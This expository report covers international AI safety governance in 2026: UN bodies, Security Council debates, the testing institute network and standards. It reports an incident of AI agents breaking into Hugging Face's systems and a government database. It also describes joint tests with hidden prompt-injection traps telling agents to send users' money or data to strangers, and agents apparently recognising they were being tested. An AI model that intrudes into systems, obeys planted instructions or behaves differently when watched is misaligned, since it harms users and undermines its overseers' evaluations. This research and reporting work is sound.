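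The panel treated the incident as a case of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not prove people could stop more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be.

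In February, the Safety Report had concluded that current systems could not yet pose such risks. The incident was new evidence, but the two documents also define loss of control differently. The Safety Report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, while the brief requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents did not meet the February definition, because people stopped them. Governments that compare the two documents could easily mistake the change in definition for a change in the danger.

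Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the whole approach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that the panel shifted blame from the company to the model by describing the agents as if they had motives. They would rely on corporate liability, which does not depend on a contested theory about catastrophe.

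They are right that language about an agent's "sacrifice" can mislead, but their account of the panel's position is somewhat one-sided. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's brief, gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and also discusses liability. Liability works best after a harm that a court can trace and a company can pay for, but the panel was worried about harms too large for one firm to cover.

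### Why governments do not approve the wording

Many people compare the Scientific Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. However, governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, while the Scientific Panel had full discretion over its preliminary report. The UN states that the Scientific Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The Safety Report's summary also needs no government approval, because its writers have full discretion over it.

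Line-by-line approval lets each government demand softer wording. It also makes the result harder to disown, since a government that has accepted every sentence cannot easily complain later that the scientists went too far. The AI groups can publish faster and more frankly, but governments have not committed themselves to the findings. The United States could stay out of one group and vote against the other without having to dispute any findings.

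This arrangement came out of a dispute. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The developing countries wanted governments to have a loose advisory link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report.

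The model that the UN chose has the advantage of speed. Oweke notes that an IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, which would be useless for a technology whose abilities can double in months. The drawback of the UN's model is less checking, and thematic briefs get even less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown how it was independent of industry or of states. On industry, they point out that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of members' interests. On states, they found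 it unclear whether governments could filter the text or who set the agenda. The UN's statement in September largely answered the question about filtering, but did not explain how the panel chooses its subjects.

They also criticised how the panel handles evidence and disagreement. Its members warned that AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but the panel's own claims about AI's abilities relied heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. Although the panel's mandate includes recording disagreements, it presented a "broad consensus" without explaining who dissented or on what. Ressa told reporters that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on". But according to the report's disclaimer, no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings all 40 members accept.

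Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. They asked for published procedures, open records of deliberation, visible disagreement, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding with a barrier between the scientists and the UN secretariat. Some of these requests go further than the IPCC, whose experts disclose their interests confidentially to a committee. At least one of the critics wants the panel to succeed, since Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

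Governments are partly to blame for the missing procedures. Oweke explains that they could not agree on detailed rules and passed a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Disclosure would let readers judge where these ties might matter, but it would not remove them.

The funding question became more serious in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties strengthen the case for publishing each member's interests before the next report, though they do not make the panel's findings false.

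Agreement between the two groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because at least four members of the Scientific Panel (Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the 2026 Safety Report. When both groups warn about loss of control, the warnings come partly from the same people. Tucker and colleagues asked whether the panel's emphasis on frontier AI reflected the weight of the evidence or the interests of its most prominent members.

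Other critics think the panel was unnecessary. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, argues that it duplicates the work of two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. On severe risks, the panel overlaps more with the Safety Report, but it reaches countries that have no nominee to the report and covers subjects the report dropped.

### Why the co-chairs make no recommendations

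At the launch in July, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommending policies would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. People can settle factual disputes with evidence, but policy choices also depend on their values. Bengio argued that mixing the two distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. Ressa added that this restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

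An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the science without success. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that scientists can still campaign as individuals. His answer depends on governments using the Dialogue to make decisions.

In practice the panel comes close to giving advice. Ressa said its firmest claim about the direction of governance was that it should shift from policing individual pieces of content to the design of the systems that produce and spread them. In the September brief, the members reviewed incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from fields such as aviation, and called them options. The list shows ministers fairly clearly what the members think is missing. Since the members cannot avoid such judgements entirely, they should explain how they chose the options.

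### Whether either report has changed a rule

The clearest proof that one of the reports influenced a law or regulation would be that its drafters cited the report as a reason for a particular duty. Agreement between a report and a later rule is weaker evidence, because legislators may have gotten the idea elsewhere.

The Safety Report had little visible effect at the summits. Bengio discussed the new edition in New Delhi at a session with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report. Bengio and colleagues noted that in the past year a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements, but they did not credit their first edition for this.

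The influence of the UN's work is easier to see, though in non-binding proposals. Like the brief, the risk framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown two months later supports independent scrutiny and incident reporting. This similarity suggests that the brief helped shape the framework, but these ideas were already common among specialists.

Governments can also impose binding measures without waiting for either group. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. The Scientific Panel had not yet published anything, and the United States had voted against its appointment.

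The preliminary report was only five months old in December 2026, too recent for much law to be expected from it. Governments have had a full edition of the Safety Report for longer, since January 2025. Its findings on unreliable tests and weak safeguards are most useful to officials who already have the power to make demands of developers.

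## The United Nations as a political forum for AI safety

Governments discuss the risks of AI in three main UN bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance hosts talks that companies, researchers and campaigners can also join. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, passes resolutions that recommend action. The Security Council has only 15 members but can issue orders that every state must obey. All three took up AI in 2026, but none has yet legally required governments or companies to make frontier AI safe.

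In the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

### Six months of consultations and two days in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in resolution 79/325. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation and share good practice and lessons learned. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules or issue instructions.

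The Assembly's president appointed two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to run the first round. Consultations began in January 2026, according to the South African news site IT-Online, and lasted six months. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,500 written submissions in their Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

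The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers.

The programme left little time for bargaining. Each of four themes had its own plenary, and a closing plenary for all participants included a segment for governments called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". If every delegation had spoken once for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours. Tammsaar had hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945 after two months of negotiation, but the delegates in Geneva had no treaty to negotiate.

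The United States took part at a fairly low level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official speaking for the EU, called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Guterres called for a global system of governance and announced several projects at the session. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) lists a child safety pledge, a network for capacity building, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. A secretary-general can launch such projects without the Dialogue's approval, but cannot make governments join or pay for them.

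### Where the co-chairs found agreement

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It is their own account of the discussion, so no government has to accept its wording. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out in full. Three closely match themes of the Geneva session, and the fourth is mostly about the UN itself.

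| Theme in Geneva | What the co-chairs found agreement on |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications of AI | AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Governance approaches should be inclusive and work together; no finding on safety itself |
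| Human rights, transparency and human oversight | Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system |

The interoperability finding comes from the fourth area, which begins with the principle that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". It then calls for more international cooperation and describes the UN as a "distinctive convening platform".

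Safety made up a quarter of the thematic programme, but no area of convergence was devoted to it. The four paragraphs mention risks in general and harms to children, but not frontier AI, testing before release, incident reporting or loss of human control, although the Scientific Panel had presented its warning about catastrophic outcomes at the same session. Governments may well have discussed these subjects without agreeing on them, but the result resembles the New Delhi declaration more than the panel's report.

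Child protection is the most specific point of agreement. Few governments want to argue against it, and the G7 leaders adopted a call for a safer digital space for minors a few weeks before the Geneva meeting. Rules that make chatbots safer for children would not necessarily address other risks, such as an AI agent hacking into a bank.

### One more session in New York

The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under new co-chairs. Their task is harder than that of López and Tammsaar, who only had to report what they heard. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the new co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas for international AI governance. Much of that work will have to happen before the session, because two days is too short to negotiate a text among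 nearly 200 governments.

The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after its New York session. The Scientific Panel's members serve until February 2029, so without a new decision by the General Assembly, they could spend almost two years writing reports after the Dialogue has ended. The high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind both bodies, coincides with the New York session and would be a natural occasion to renew the Dialogue.

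### Why General Assembly resolutions do not bind states

The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to discuss almost any international question, but on most questions it can only make recommendations. Every member state has one vote, whether it has ten thousand inhabitants or more than a billion. Large states probably would not have accepted that rule if a majority of small states could impose laws on them.

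The Assembly has power over the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, its subsidiary bodies and many appointments. It could therefore create the Scientific Panel and appoint the 40 members in February 2026 over American objections, but it could not order the United States to give those members access to a model in an American laboratory. The Assembly can also approve the text of a treaty, but the treaty binds only the states that join it.

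Most resolutions start in one of six main committees, and every member state has a seat on each. The Second Committee deals with economic and development questions. It recommends drafts to the full Assembly, called the plenary, which decides whether to adopt them. In 2025 the United Nations published a typical list of the committee's recommendations, which began with a draft on information technology for development. Since the same states vote at both stages, the plenary seldom reverses a committee's decision.

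### The vote on Russia's draft

In late November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The text would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and also covers support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report based on an interview with a Russian diplomat, gives 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47. The second is the better figure because it brings the number of states voting to 183, the same as for a draft on sand and dust storms that the committee also approved and one fewer than for a draft on trade. With 42 abstentions, the total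 would be only 178.

Supporters and opponents argued mostly about who should steer the UN's work on AI and said little about the dangers of the technology:

- **Russia** denied that the draft created duplicate processes. Dmitry Chumakov, its deputy ambassador, told Sputnik that Russia had deliberately kept the text free of politics, and that Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology.
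- **Cuba** said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and writing the rules for it.
- **The EU**, represented by Ireland, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also said that the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun.
- **The United States** complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
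- **Canada**, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- **Mexico** voted in favour but asked other states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.
- **Zambia** abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

Britain said that the vote itself proved the lack of consensus. Opposition had indeed grown since February, when only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel. In November, EU countries, Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted no, on a text meant to support the panel and the Dialogue. Most of the new opponents objected to a Russian text that might change the instructions for both bodies, rather than to the bodies themselves. Mexico voted yes but evidently shared some of that worry.

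Zambia raised the most practical objection, that a government can have a seat at the Dialogue and still lack the money to send experts to New York or prepare a position. The Russian draft's sponsors presented it as a text for developing countries, but Zambia did not think it adequately solved this problem.

The draft is a committee recommendation until the plenary adopts it, and Sputnik reported that the plenary would consider it in December 2026. The committee's majority would be enough to adopt it if it held, but the 79 supporters are only 41% of the UN's members. Adoption would change what the UN is asked to do about AI, but it would not oblige Russia, the United States or any other state to regulate AI models.

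### What the Security Council could order

Under the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* lists the Security Council's main tools as negotiation, sanctions and authorising force. The Security Council must find that a situation threatens international peace before it can use its strongest powers. A decision then needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) can veto it by voting against it.

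The UN Security Council has used its binding powers to make states pass laws. In resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, it ordered every state to prohibit non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That duty already applies when a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help it make or acquire such weapons. A similar resolution on AI could oblige each state to pass laws requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents.

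The five permanent members agreed in 2004 because none of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons. They have less in common on AI. In 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 118 to 9 for a non-binding text on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations. France and Russia voted against it, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States did too. American diplomats criticised another military AI text that year as a step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. States that oppose a non-binding text are unlikely to let a binding version through.

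The Council has more freedom to talk, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions and one permanent member therefore cannot keep a subject off the agenda. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a debate on AI on 24 September 2025, in which members differed on whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On 31 December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the statement recognised both AI's potential and the significant risks of irresponsible use. The four countries cannot speak for the 15-member Council, and only France among them has a veto.

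### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France had to explain why the subject belonged before the Council, since most frontier models are civilian products. It argued that the models make dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more widely available.

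Recent incidents strengthened the French case. The Scientific Panel had just published its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

Four outside speakers addressed the Council: Yoshua Bengio for the panel, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their proposals. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, and for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another.

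Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify one another's promises, and to have common tests for misuse and loss of control. Delangue proposed making companies share full records of what their agents do. He was the most sceptical of the four about frightening language, and thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

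The executives' support for common rules is notable, but they have a business interest in those rules. Common standards could spare large developers the cost of complying with different rules in each country, and Delangue's preference for open-source AI suits his company, which hosts open models. Still, all four speakers wanted better incident reporting, including Altman, even though his company would have had a great deal to report. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

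The permanent members were much further apart:

| Permanent member | Position at the briefing |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together within the UN and build a global governance mechanism |
| China | States should cooperate more closely and give development and security equal weight |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe, that companies are transparent and that countries can guard against incidents |
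| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue must not turn into global governance |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and talks should be between governments and by consensus |

Michael Kratsios, who had rejected centralised oversight in New Delhi, again spoke for the United States. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as saying that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance". Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, responded by appealing for solidarity and for AI that benefits humanity, according to Xinhua. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared global governance.

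China can hold its position more easily while nobody has put a concrete rule to a vote. In Xinhua's account, Fu did not propose that outsiders inspect Chinese models, and China might resist such a proposal as firmly as the United States. The United States, by refusing, has at least made clear what it would block. Russia also insisted on national control, so at least two of the five states with a veto had reasons to use it against a global regulator. Two months later, Russia got its own draft through the Second Committee by majority vote, although it had told the Council that talks on AI must rest on consensus.

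### The debate of 24 November

The Council returned to AI on 24 November, the day after the Bridgetown summit, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua reported that Guterres repeated his call for a risk management framework and asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking their risks. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Council that the median time from the discovery of a software weakness to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours.

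Much of Guterres's speech was about war. He said that AI was shaping the choice of targets and that humans alone must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He again asked states to start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. These subjects are outside the Scientific Panel's mandate, and the Russian draft is also limited to civilian AI. The Council can address both civilian and military AI, which is useful because the same model can write hospital software and find weaknesses in an enemy's power grid.

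Guterres told the Security Council that it had a special duty to stop competition over new technologies from endangering peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility. Two of those countries, the United States and China, can veto any Council resolution that would make that responsibility binding.

### Legitimacy and the lowest common denominator

The main argument for working through the UN is that AI affects countries that have no seat in the G7 or the OECD. The Center on International Cooperation sees the UN's advantage in its combination of universal membership and political legitimacy, since all countries take part on formally equal terms. Tanner and colleagues report that more than one participant at a Brookings discussion in July called Geneva the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

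Legitimacy also helps governments cooperate. If an AI agent attacks computers in 40 countries, investigators need records from all of them, and a government is more likely to share records under rules it helped write. Hickok and colleagues add that the UN has produced widely accepted norms before, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. They belong to an advocacy group that says its proposal influenced the plan for the Scientific Panel, so they have some stake in the UN's success.

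The argument against using the UN as a forum for AI safety is that a text everyone can accept contains only what the most reluctant government will tolerate. The Center on International Cooperation, which supports the Dialogue, concedes that the source of the Dialogue's legitimacy is also its greatest challenge. Some participants at the Brookings discussion found the Geneva talks abstract. After the Council's 2025 debate, the Stimson Center also complained about the UN's speed, describing many of its procedures as designed "in an era of telegrams".

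So far the critics are more convincing on content, because the four areas of convergence contain nothing that would make a developer change how it tests a model. Majority voting can get around the most reluctant government, but the Russian draft passed without the support of the United States, the EU or Britain. A rule on frontier AI that left out the United States would miss most of the leading developers.

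Universal membership only partly explains this. The New Delhi declaration contained just as little on safety, even though its host could choose the wording without going through the UN. Any smaller forum that includes the United States will meet the same American resistance as the UN. A forum that excludes the United States could agree on more but would have little power over American companies.

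The UN's claim to legitimacy has limits. Thirty member states sent no delegation to Geneva, and Zambia's complaint suggests that a lack of money will keep some from participating fully in New York. One participant at the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra, without creating new frameworks.

A common definition of an AI incident would be a realistic aim for May 2027. All four outside speakers at the September briefing wanted better reporting, and the United States and China reached a narrow bilateral agreement on AI incidents at about the same time. A definition doesn't require a global overseer, so American objections might not block it. Governments would still need national laws or the companies' consent to get the reports.

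## Model testing, technical standards and company reporting

Specialists outside the summits and the UN work on how to test models, how companies should manage their risks, and what companies should tell the public. Government testing institutes compare methods through a ten-member network. Standards organisations write requirements that auditors can check. The OECD collects company reports for the G7 and classifies AI incidents.

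### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only middle-income country in the network, and China is not a member. The network's *Mission Statement* sets out the institute heads' plan to align their research, testing and guidance, which it calls "crucial to international AI safety".

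Thirteen months later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the network's work mainly as a way to build public trust so that people and businesses adopt AI. Two members had already renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later.

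The new name is easier for the American government to accept. The United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel but stayed in the network, where members compare methods and do not propose rules. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement (NIST, 2026).

The network's joint tests had focused on methods from the start, so the new name describes its work fairly well. But the members also moved further from setting the risk thresholds ministers had planned in Seoul. Institutes can measure how well a model breaks into computers without agreeing on what level of that ability poses too much risk.

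### Testing AI agents in nine languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of a single model in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the test as a proof of concept. Singapore, Japan and Britain led another in February 2025 to see whether results change with the language of the test. The network's third and largest exercise tested AI agents. All of the ten members except the United States took part, according to the evaluation report *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

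Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents could use simulated software tools, which had no effect on the outside world. The report does not name the models. Model A was large and closed, while Model B was smaller and had open weights, which means that anyone can download it. The tasks were of three kinds:

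- **Harmful requests**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- **Harmless requests with a hidden trap.** A file or web page that the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent passed if the trap failed and it did not refuse the harmless part.
- **Harmless requests that were vague or risky**, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it finished the job safely or asked the user what to do.

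Native speakers helped check the translations, and people graded each agent's reasoning, actions and final answer. The institutes also had two other models, C and D, grade the same material to see whether AI graders could replace human ones.

| Model | What the institutes measured | Lowest language | Highest language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (agent) | Tasks passed | 33% | 57% | 46% |
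| B (agent) | Tasks passed | 14% | 35% | 23% |
| C (grader) | Disagreement with human graders | 15% | 36% | 23% |
| D (grader) | Disagreement with human graders | 23% | 41% | 28% |

These pass rates are far lower than those in the network's earlier test of ordinary conversation, where the best results reached about 99%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that safeguards built for chat work less well when a model can take actions.

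Language made less difference than one might expect. English had a slight advantage overall, at about 40%, but this came from Model A alone. The AI graders were a bigger problem, because they were too lenient in most languages and disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. An institute that relied on automated grading to save money would therefore get its least reliable grades in languages where it probably has few human testers to correct them.

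Model A passed 46% of cases, but the other 54% may include some without dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some of the harmless tasks, could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some agents also passed by avoiding a trap only because they copied the hidden instruction as ordinary text, without recognising it as an instruction. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

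In at least seven of the English cases, the agents appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. One agreed to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number, while advising the user to run "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The researchers thought more realistic tools might reduce the problem. The International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly recognise tests, which suggests that the problem will get harder to reduce as models improve.

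### Why small settings matter

The UK AISI led a separate set of cybersecurity tests in the same exercise. According to its summary, *International joint testing exercise*, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on a shared set of hacking problems. They started from identical settings and then varied them one at a time.

When the testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, one model's accuracy fell and the other's hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks were still solvable, but these faults may have caused some of the low scores.

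Results like these matter for any future rule that sets a threshold. If two countries ban the release of models that solve more than half of a set of hacking problems, but test at different settings, the same model could be legal in one country and illegal in the other.

The network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, has written its first shared guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Members completed it around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is mainly for independent evaluators outside government. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should explain their methods openly but withhold details that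 could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

The network took 20 months from its first meeting to produce the guide. Members have postponed further guidance on AI agents, although agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What an institute cannot demand

An institute can test only the models it has access to. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It also cannot block a release if it finds something alarming. The American government made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026, but it used export-control law, not a power of its testing institute. The EU is a partial exception because its member of the network, the AI Office, is also a regulator, with powers that come from the EU AI Act rather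 than the network.

The British institute's access to new models depends on goodwill and can be interrupted. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The stated aim was to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies," a senior official told Politico. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

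The administration later withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the press reports of the request and of its withdrawal. Anthropic had withheld its model before the first report, so the actual gap was probably somewhat longer. Even a short gap is awkward for an institute that mainly tests models before release. The institute can still study a model once it is on sale, as any customer can, but by then criminals can use it too.

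Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point to the dozens of vulnerabilities that the British institute has found through pre-release tests. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect. Companies also get expert scrutiny that they might resist if it came with the threat of a ban. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it do more research on how to trace what AI agents do and set requirements for private firms that evaluate AI.

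This would make the institute useful in more ways, but it would not replace early access. More countries will face the same difficulty. Germany formally decided on 8 June 2026 to create its own institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*), and most of the models it will want to test are American or Chinese.

### How ISO and IEC made a standard for managing AI

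Testing institutes measure models, while standards organisations mostly write requirements for the companies that make and use them. The best-known set of requirements is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The members of both organisations are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, includes China and the United States, which have one vote each.

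A standard like 42001 goes through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** A national body or an existing committee proposes a new standard. The committee's member countries vote on whether to start, and several of them have to promise experts for the work.
2. **Drafting.** A working group of experts writes the text. The experts come from companies, universities, government agencies and consultancies. The committee circulates drafts, and national bodies send comments until most objections have gone.
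3. **National votes.** All national bodies may vote on the full draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text needs technical changes, a final draft goes through another vote under the same rule.
4. **Publication and certification.** ISO and IEC sell the standard but do not check who follows it. A company that wants a certificate hires an independent certification firm, whose auditors examine its documents and then its actual practice. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

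To pass an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, a procedure for assessing risks, and an assessment of how its systems may affect individuals and society. It must also monitor the results and correct mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. The company may leave out controls that do not apply if it explains why.

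The standard applies to an organisation's management and does not set a test that a model must pass. A developer could hold a valid certificate and still release a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, if it had followed its own procedures for assessing the risk. A certificate mainly gives customers some assurance that the company has such procedures and uses them.

### European standards that support the AI Act

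In the EU, a voluntary standard can gain legal weight. The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. National standards bodies then comment and vote on each draft in a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

A published standard changes a company's legal position only after the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks that the text accurately reflects the law, according to its guidance on standardisation. A company that follows a cited standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the company had broken the law. Companies may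 comply in another way, but they would have to justify it themselves.

JTC 21 has worked slowly. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut that would let them skip the formal vote on a delayed standard if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. The shortcut saves months, but a mistake that a national body finds during the enquiry may still be published.

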